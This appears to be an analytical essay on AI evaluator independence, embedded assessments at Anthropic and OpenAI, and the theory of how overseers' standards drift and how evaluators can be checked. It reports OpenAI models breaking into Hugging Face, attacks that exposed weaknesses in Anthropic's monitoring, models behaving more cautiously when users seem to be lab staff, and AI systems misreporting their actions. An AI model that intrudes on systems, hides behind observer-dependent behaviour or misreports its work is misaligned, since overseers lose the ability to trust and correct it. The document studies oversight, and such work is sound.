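The prospect of a new job can distort evaluators' judgement before they leave their current one. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers relative to other agencies' ratings of the same companies, but not their ratings of other companies. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), however, found that for lawyers who enforced American securities law, the prospect of a career in private practice seemed mostly to encourage tougher enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. That incentive may be weaker for AI evaluators, who might want to work for the company they are assessing.

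### From remote tests to desks in the office

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested AI models over an internet connection before release and couldn't see how a company used and monitored its models internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, including the one above.

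In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six to clarify questions and work around gaps in the data. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant systems.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators continuously and giving them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, and other company leaders expressed support. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

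Two specialists interviewed for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* worried about the social side of this arrangement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, pictured auditors going to staff drinks on Fridays and finding it hard to criticise people who had become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The factory audits give this worry some support, but neither specialist cited evidence that it had happened to an AI evaluator. Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Talking to those people helps an evaluator understand the company, but it could also make her sympathetic to it.

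### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations, including METR. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, founded and chairs it. On 18 September 2026, the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. Transluce's *Governance* page has since put the number above 200. The letter has five conditions:

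- Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Companies should host several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their access and the terms of their work. Redactions should be narrow and last for a limited time.
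- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The ban on payment that depends on findings would still allow the company under assessment to pay a flat fee, which was dangerous in Gujarat as long as the plant also chose the auditor. The fourth condition addresses this danger better, because evaluators with secure funding could afford to lose a client.

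The letter cites AEF-1, a standard the forum published in December 2025, as one example of how to put such conditions into practice. Evaluators use the standard's checklist to state how independent they were in a particular assessment.

Joe Bak-Coleman has attacked both the forum and its standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies. Five days later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) searched AEF-1 for loopholes. The standard's wording and the September letter support the main objections only in part.

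| Bak-Coleman's objection | AEF-1 | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may have just left a company or be discussing a job there | Asks whether staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor; also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts | Evaluators should disclose and mitigate potential conflicts |
| A competitor may control the evaluator | Rules out control by the assessed company; requires disclosure of a competitor's shareholding | AI companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators |
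| An evaluator may soften a report to keep its access | No remedy, according to Bak-Coleman | Protection from retaliation, with lawsuits and funding as the examples |
| Donors may own stakes in AI companies | No duty to disclose donors' stakes, according to Bak-Coleman | Funding should survive unflattering findings |

The objection about jobs is a good one. One of the evaluators in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman could cite them. AEF-1's general clause arguably required that disclosure, but a specific question about recent and possible future jobs would make such ties harder to leave out by mistake. Many medical and scientific journals already ask authors about ties from recent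 years. Disclosure may also be too weak a remedy, since the credit analysts inflated ratings before they moved. Taking the person off the assessment would be safer.

The objection about competitors also has a real example. In November 2026, OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. The letter is a little stricter because it covers ownership by any leading AI company, though it doesn't say whether a small shareholding counts. The obvious worry is that Goodfire might be too hard on OpenAI, so this conflict of interest wouldn't produce the usual kind of capture.

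The objection about donors is harder to assess. Funding from a charity gives an evaluator some protection, because the AI company can't stop the charity's grant after a bad report. But if the charity's founder has a fortune in AI shares, the evaluator may still hesitate to publish something that would lower their value. Bak-Coleman shows that such ties exist but doesn't compare the findings of evaluators with and without them.

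People involved in the forum replied to the first essay by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The second essay appeared only on 3 December, so the forum has had little time to answer its specific objections. METR's own policy comes closest to an answer. Under it, METR asks staff to list every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman accepts that test but thinks the evaluators fail it. METR's staff, who aren't outsiders, have to judge what a reasonable outsider would think.

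### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside assessment of an AI company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

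METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate varies with the method.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
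| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. Lorica adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

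Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it shared its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

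On the same day as its assessment, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had seen a private version, which was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but also that its speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

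METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because the threshold was set at 2, just as a reported pollution reading slightly under the limit mattered in Gujarat.

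### Was METR captured?

METR's record is evidence against simple capture, in which an evaluator protects the company to keep its money or access. Before the disagreement over the August report, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR found several problems with Anthropic's analysis of a staff survey, including the small sample. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR its longest and deepest access yet, so at least in this case, an evaluator kept its access after publicly criticizing the company.

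The headline finding is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks. Amodei had argued in September that AI was speeding up AI research and that the industry should slow down, so METR's estimate supported Anthropic's public position. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports are better evidence, because they questioned the company's candour and had no obvious benefit for it.

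METR's staff and Anthropic's staff may share an outlook despite the criticisms and the headline. They may have similar training, read the same work and worry about the same dangers. If so, they could argue over whether a figure is 1.9 or 2 and never ask a question that would occur to a labour inspector or a competition lawyer. A shared outlook would show more in their choice of topics than in their answers. Using several evaluators with different expertise, as the forum recommends, would help only if those evaluators think differently.

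METR's dependence on access is much clearer. Anthropic decided what METR could see, and then which of the most important evidence the public could see. Even if this didn't affect METR's judgement, outsiders have to take much of it on trust, because they couldn't tell if a captured evaluator had published the same conclusions with the same redactions. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sincere, since detailed advice on speeding up AI research could help its competitors. In that case, a second evaluator with the same clearance could read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions. The public would then have two opinions to rely on, although Anthropic would probably have to give both evaluators access.

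### Evaluators who use the company's models

A company's model can also change an evaluator through its answers, without any pressure from the company and even if the company would prefer that it didn't. Earlier sections described people whose opinions shifted after they wrote with a biased AI assistant, and people who picked up an AI's errors by working with it. This influence differs from capture, which works through the evaluator's relationship with the company.

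Both kinds of dependence can occur together when evaluators use a company's models to assess that company. METR mostly used its free access to Anthropic's models to analyse data. At OpenAI, the incident was so large that METR and Redwood Research handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If a model misses a certain kind of failure in transcripts from its own model family, the evaluator may miss it too. This is plausible because AI judges often favour text from related models, though nobody has shown that it affected either investigation. Free access also creates a small dependence of the ordinary kind, because an evaluator that has built its methods around one company's models would find it hard to work without them.

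Evaluators can separate the two influences by repeating part of an analysis with a different company's model. If the result changes, one of the models has distorted it. If the result stays the same, any remaining bias more likely comes from the people or the choice of evidence, which a second model wouldn't correct.

A model may also behave differently depending on who is using it. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. An embedded evaluator with an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and even an accurate report of what she saw would then be too favourable.

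### Structural risk and demonstrated bias

No published study has measured capture among AI evaluators. The evidence shows that evaluators depend on AI companies for access, that some move between jobs at evaluation organisations and at those companies, and that their donors overlap. Bias would be unsurprising under these conditions, but demonstrating it would require showing that evaluators with such ties reach more favourable conclusions than other evaluators would from the same evidence.

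Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's essay, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argued that people diagnose capture too easily. They held that a convincing case must show that decisions moved away from the public interest and that the industry acted to bring this about. The Gujarat study measured the false readings directly, and the study of credit analysts had other agencies' ratings for comparison. AI evaluators rarely assess the same model with the same access, so their reports usually can't be compared in this way.

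An experiment could still test for bias. Researchers could remove everything that identifies the company from a file of test results and transcripts, then ask analysts to rate the risk. Half would see the file under the company's real name and half under an invented one. If analysts with ties to the company rated the risk lower under its real name and other analysts didn't, the ties would be the likely reason. The forum has only twelve member organisations, so the study would have to compare individual analysts. It would also miss bias in which evidence evaluators ask for.

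Until someone does such a study, the lack of evidence of bias is only weak evidence that there is none. In Gujarat, the regulator received audit reports that looked normal, and only the back-checks showed how wrong they were.

### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits of AI companies. Under its law SB 315, enacted in July 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, a large developer must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether it complies.

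The law describes the audit as independent, but the word "retain" leaves the choice of auditor with the developer. Gujarat's old system also described its audits as independent and let the plant choose the auditor. The risk may be smaller with AI companies, because they have public reputations to protect and journalists and competitors will read about their audits. But a company could still look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor could still worry about losing next year's contract.

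Other American laws and bills, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, try different approaches.

| Law or bill | Main provision on evaluators | Must developers get assessed? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Qualified third party, hired by the developer | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state designates independent verification organisations | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state selects up to five organisations for a pilot | The law creates a pilot programme |
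| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | The Department of Commerce licenses the assessors | Yes, every six months, if it passes |

Licensing can exclude evaluators who lack skill or have obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator, so the example of the five honest evaluators would still apply. An audit's scope also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools. The audits under that law seem to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

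Some proposals would stop AI companies from paying their evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate institution to handle accreditation and funding. A common fund would keep any single company from punishing an evaluator, but if the companies ran it together, evaluators might avoid findings that all the companies disliked. An independent clearinghouse would be closer to what worked in Gujarat, particularly if it also assigned evaluators to companies.

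Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators, some of whom know one company's systems far better than another's. Back-checks would be easier to introduce. Companies could keep hiring their own auditors, and Illinois could choose and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of each audit's tests. Auditors who didn't know which tests would be repeated would have a reason to report all of them honestly.

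## When a change in the overseer is learning and when it is a loss

Suppose a teacher reads several excellent essays that ignore the structure her rubric requires, and she drops the requirement. Suppose also that a building inspector stops writing up blocked fire exits after a year of visiting badly maintained buildings. Most people would say that the teacher has learned something and the inspector has been worn down. But both now apply a different standard, and having them rescore old cases would reveal the shift. Both are now too lenient by their old standards and used to be too strict by their new ones.

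*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates learning, which leaves people better informed, from genuine value change, which does not. Genuine value change can come from drift, deliberate choice or some transforming experience. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that anyone who trains an AI system on people's moral judgements has to know why those judgements changed. The later judgements deserve more weight if people have worked out what they think, and less if they have stopped considering all the information in front of them. The person who changed may not be able to say which happened, so a test that doesn't rely on her own account would help.

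### Approval by the earlier or the later self

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system moves from state to state by choosing actions and tries to collect the highest total reward. The usual version has one fixed reward function. In theirs, the reward also depends on *θ*, which stands for anything in a person's mind that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs, preferences and mood:

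total reward = sum over all steps of *R*(state, action, next state; *θ*)

The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the state of the world, so somebody has to decide which *θ* to use in the sum.

In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially hates them and would rate the first −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would rate each later one +100. Over three steps, his ratings would add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

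| Whose ratings count | What the system does to Bob | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The earlier Bob's | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one | Locks in whatever people thought first |
| The later Bob's | Converts him, even with a single step | Accepts any influence that leaves people satisfied |
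| Both Bobs' | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

An overseer must decide whether to accept a change that has already happened, but the same tests fail in similar ways. A rater who discovers that a model invents its sources may start to demand working links. She is now rejecting answers that were good by her earlier standard. Her earlier self might agree with the change after seeing the evidence, but someone has to choose that evidence. A model trained to argue persuasively for wrong answers could also persuade her earlier self.

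Following the earlier self's wishes can also leave the later self miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a character called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this ambition keeps him writing poetry for as long as it runs, at a reward of −10 per step.

Approval by the later self is a worse test for overseers, because the inspector, who sincerely thinks his old reports were fussy, would pass. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this test, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that wins them over raises its rating, including flattery and an authoritative tone.

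Carroll and colleagues' own proposed rule accepts a plan only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. If several plans qualify, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that this rule is trivial because inaction always passes. This slightly overstates the problem. Inaction passes because it ties with itself, but the rule prefers a better plan if all the selves accept it. However, selves with very different values may accept nothing except inaction, which for an overseer would mean keeping the old standard, however outdated.

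Kanwal and Tran suggest limits on how an AI system may change a person. Coherence requires that the system not create too much total conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Endorsement requires that, at the end, she not wish things had gone some other way that was readily available. The inspector could meet both limits. He has no regrets, and if he has also stopped caring about fire safety, his preferences are fully consistent. Kanwal and Tran also require that changes rest on good evidence and don't involve manipulation, which depends on how the person came to her current views.

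### How the change came about

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes in preference from manipulation. But a change can be bad without manipulation. Nobody tricked the inspector or, on Vaughan's account, the engineers who came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals.

A change can also be good even if manipulation caused it. Suppose a rival company spreads a false rumour that a model steals passwords. A reviewer believes it, starts reading the model's code closely, and finds several real security flaws. She keeps reading closely after learning that the rumour was false, and she has good reason to, because the habit helped her find those flaws.

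Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter version, which uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI system. This makes some sense for Bob but little for a rater, who would never have learned that the model invents sources if she hadn't seen its answers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that using this test means giving up on AI helping people improve more than they would have on their own.

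A more promising idea from Franklin and colleagues is that people have preferences about how their preferences change. A reviewer could write down in advance that new evidence of errors is an acceptable reason to change her standard, but that tiredness, deadlines and a pleasant writing style are not. Writing this beforehand keeps her from choosing the test after she has changed. But she would still have to recognize what caused the change, and a persuasive false argument looks like evidence.

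### Better predictions

Another test is whether the new standard better predicts outcomes outside the loop, which don't depend on whether anybody approves of the standard. The teacher could check whether the students she now marks highly go on to write well at university, and a code reviewer could check whether the changes she now approves cause fewer crashes.

A building inspector's standard can get worse even if he still ranks buildings by danger as accurately as before, because he may pass more of them. In signal detection terms, his criterion has moved but his sensitivity hasn't. Whether he has got worse depends on how much harm it does to pass a dangerous building compared with failing a safe one.

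A standard can also predict the wrong thing. An inspector who learned which violations lead to lawsuits would make better predictions but might protect fewer people. For some judgements, such as whether a chatbot's tone is condescending, people may not agree on any outcome that would settle the matter.

Prediction is still the most useful of these tests where it applies, because it can show that both the earlier and the later self are wrong. Someone still has to choose which outcomes to predict and how to weigh the harms.

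### Questions that people have to decide

Von Foerster built his ethics on choices of this kind. In his 1991 lecture, he called a question decidable if the rules people use to ask it already fix the answer, as with whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. Other questions are undecidable in principle, and he argued that only these leave people anything to decide. Because nothing forces the answer, people are responsible for the one they choose. He called objectivity "a popular device for avoiding responsibility", because an observer who leaves herself out of the description becomes a copying machine, which nobody can blame.

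This argument applies well to a company that defends a flattering model by pointing out that users preferred it, because the company chose to count their clicks.

Von Foerster's distinction between decidable and undecidable questions is less convincing. He called the origin of the universe undecidable because "Nobody was there to watch it," but detectives can solve crimes that nobody witnessed. Difficulty doesn't make a question a matter of choice either. Von Foerster treated Fermat's Last Theorem as decidable but still unsolved, and Andrew Wiles proved it a few years later. It is also hard to establish whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a company can't settle that by choosing an answer.

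*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) traces radical constructivism, the view that people construct their knowledge instead of copying it from an independent world, to the principle that there are no observations without observers. A realist would reply that some errors show up whatever the observer thinks. A link to an invented article leads nowhere even if every rater approves of it, and the shuttle's seals failed although the engineers had accepted the damage. Von Foerster could agree about the link, since he accepted that some questions have definite answers, but he and the realist would disagree about how many do.

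Johnson (2026) makes a newer case for the constructivist side in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney. Johnson argues that a prompt or a test helps create the behaviour that the evaluator then observes, and calls this position participatory realism. In one demonstration, Google's model PaLM was asked a survey question about the importance of religion in four wordings, such as "how important" and "how unimportant", and the wording affected the answers. Johnson explains why the model had no fixed answer beforehand by analogy with Bell's theorem, a result in quantum physics about whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them.

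The demonstration is stronger than the analogy. A language model's output follows from its weights, the exact prompt and the random numbers used to pick each word. Each wording has an answer, even if no single answer holds for all wordings. Johnson also corrects for the evaluator's influence by averaging over reworded prompts and adjusting for the model's bias towards particular answer options. Someone who thought evaluators could only participate, and never measure, would have little reason to make these corrections.

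Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that evaluation can change what people mean by the ability they are testing. This influence is deeper than the one described by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working once people aim for it, and assumes that the thing they wanted to measure stays the same. If raters reward confident answers for long enough, "helpful" may come to mean "confident", and nobody will notice what the scores miss.

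Yet a realist could accept the proposed remedy. A benchmark fails if a system without the claimed ability can pass it. Kalaitzidis would also abandon the method if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions just as well.

### Correcting for known observer effects

Von Foerster called it nonsense to keep the observer's properties out of a description. His argument supports modest corrections, such as adjusting for a strict rater, because a company has to include the rater's properties in the description to make them. Much of the measurement described earlier depends on this kind of correction. A reader learns more about the observer from "this answer scored 6, from a rater who usually scores a point below her colleagues" than from "this answer scored 6".

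Whoever makes the correction is an observer too, as he could object, but she can still correct the rater if her faults differ from the rater's. A shopkeeper can discover that a scale reads 2 kilograms too heavy by using a second scale that is off by 1 percent. The method fails only when both observers are wrong in the same way, as when a whole group of raters has become stricter together.

It is harder to decide which of an observer's properties cause errors. Suppose former nurses score medical answers half a point lower than other raters. If the nurses are merely stricter, the company should add the half point back, but if they notice dangerous advice that the others miss, it should keep their scores and correct the other raters'. Checking the answers for medical mistakes could show which is true, though the scores are the same in both cases. If the difference concerned tone, the company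 would have to choose whose taste to follow, and von Foerster would be right to hold it responsible for that choice.

### Observers with a purpose

In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* (2022), Mick Ashby, who looks after the digital archive of W. Ross Ashby's work, criticised second-order cybernetics from within the field. He argues that a pure observer has no purpose except observing, and that anyone with another purpose can be described more exactly, for example as a "modeller" or "auditor". He thinks the vagueness of "observer" let cybernetics drift into philosophy. This is a little unfair to von Foerster, who presented his definition of second-order cybernetics alongside Pask's, in which observers state their own purpose.

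Ashby would define a regulator's order by counting models instead of observers. A first-order regulator needs a model of the system it regulates. A second-order regulator also needs a model of itself, as a two-armed robot does to keep working after one arm breaks. A third-order regulator also has a model of acceptable behaviour, which it uses to veto actions.

A review team likewise needs to know how the AI system behaves, how often the team itself misses faults, and what it should refuse to accept. Planted faults help with the second. But Ashby equates acceptable behaviour with whatever the surrounding culture accepts, and describes no way to check changes to the model of acceptable behaviour. The worn-down inspector has such a model too, and that model is what changed. Ashby also notes that second-order cybernetics is ethically neutral, since people can use it for good or evil. Knowing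 that a loop has changed an overseer doesn't show whether the change was good.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Most of these checks need someone to check the overseer, which raises the question of who checks that person. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proved some limits on such a chain of checkers. The theory describes each evaluator or AI system by the things it can't tell apart. In Mahran's worked example, a judge reads solutions that end in a digit from 0 to 9 and have either valid or flawed reasoning, which makes 20 kinds of solution. If she looks only at the last digit, she sorts them into 10 groups and can't tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning within each group.

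Suppose a judge tests an AI system by sending it a solution and asking for one that looks the same to her. A system that misreads 8 as 3 has to reply to both digits in the same way, so she will catch it. But a system that can spot flawed reasoning can behave exactly like one that can't. A pass therefore shows that the system notices everything the judge notices, but not that it notices nothing more.

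The same reasoning applies when someone tests her own supervisor. A junior reviewer can rule out a supervisor who misses distinctions that she draws herself. She can confirm that a supervisor is sharper only if the supervisor responds differently to two cases that look identical to her. Even then, she can't tell whether the responses are right, because any test she could grade would accept the same answers for both cases. Mahran concludes that nobody can verify that their own supervisor is adequate on such cases. A sharper evaluator could, but someone would then have to certify that evaluator. If the number of cases is finite, this chain of evaluators has a top, but nobody can establish that any particular evaluator is at the top.

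The proofs assume that behaviour depends only on what an evaluator or system perceives, that perception is all or nothing, and that nothing carries over from one test to the next. Some also require testing every possible input, which isn't feasible. Mahran relaxes the assumption that replies are fixed. If a system that can't tell two inputs apart answers at random, its chance of passing on both is at most 1 in 4, or about 1 in 1,000 if each input is tested five times.

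The assumption that nothing carries over excludes a rater whose standard gradually changes. Someone could still treat the rater in March and the rater in May as two evaluators and compare which distinctions each can make. This partly answers whether she has learned or lost something. A doctor who no longer recognizes a flat growth has lost a distinction, while a teacher who now notices a second kind of good structure has gained one. The inspector has done neither, because he can still tell a blocked exit from a clear one and has only changed how he responds to it.

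Several partial checks survive Mahran's result.

| Check | What it can reveal | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Test a supervisor on distinctions the tester can draw | The supervisor misses some of them | The supervisor is trying to pass |
| Test someone's claim to tell two things apart | The claim is false | The tester can tell them apart |
| Add another monitor | Differences that nobody noticed before | It notices something all the existing monitors miss |
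| Compare several sources of evidence | An AI system is misreporting what it did | A source it can't influence would show the difference |

The third check explains why ten copies of one AI judge are little better than one at finding new kinds of fault. The fourth is a reason to trust records that an AI system can't edit more than the system's own explanation of what it did.

Outcomes offer another way around the chain. A client who can't recognize a cracked beam can still see whether the bridge has fallen. In Mahran's terms, seeing the result of a load test makes a person a sharper evaluator. Mahran's theory implies limits on how people establish facts, not doubt about whether facts exist. It is often easy to test software by running it, but for a model that might cause a catastrophe, waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose of oversight.

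### What second-order cybernetics adds

A sceptic could say that other fields had already done the useful work. Exam statisticians measure how strict raters are, psychologists separate sensitivity from criterion, and economists study how industries influence their regulators. Mahran's theory builds partly on a 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell, who proved that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision if and only if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker also published a paper on changing tastes in 1971, three years before von Foerster drew his distinction.

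Even explaining the ability to revise goals doesn't require a theory of observers. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They treat being unable to change a goal, or swapping a productive goal for an unproductive one, as ways to lose control. Their account combines ordinary cybernetics with control theory and research on management.

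Some attempts to apply the second-order idea to AI mostly give new names to known ideas. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes RLHF as second-order regulation because a reward model governs the model it trains, but putting one controller on top of another doesn't create an observer who changes with what she observes. The paper also derives a tension between stability and adaptation that machine learning researchers already knew. More usefully, it suggests measuring whether a system gets better at improving, separately from its score on the task. For oversight, that would mean tracking changes in the overseer's standard separately from changes in the scores.

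The best argument for second-order cybernetics is that it directs attention to the people who design the measurements. An exam statistician corrects for a rater's strictness but usually treats the correction as outside the exam. Von Foerster observed that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory has to account for its own author. Likewise, a company that builds an alarm to detect drift in its raters should ask whether the people who chose the anchor answers have drifted too. The hospital scheme described at the start had no such check on its safety officers. Someone using measurement theory or economics could also notice this gap, but neither field makes it the first thing to look for.

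This makes second-order cybernetics a source of questions more than a method for answering them. Researchers could test whether it is a good source by giving several teams the same plan for overseeing an AI system and asking them to list the ways it might fail. Half the teams would use an ordinary audit checklist. The others would use the same checklist and also draw themselves, and whoever wrote the plan, into the diagram. If the second group didn't find more of the feedback effects that later turned up in practice, the sceptic would have the better case.
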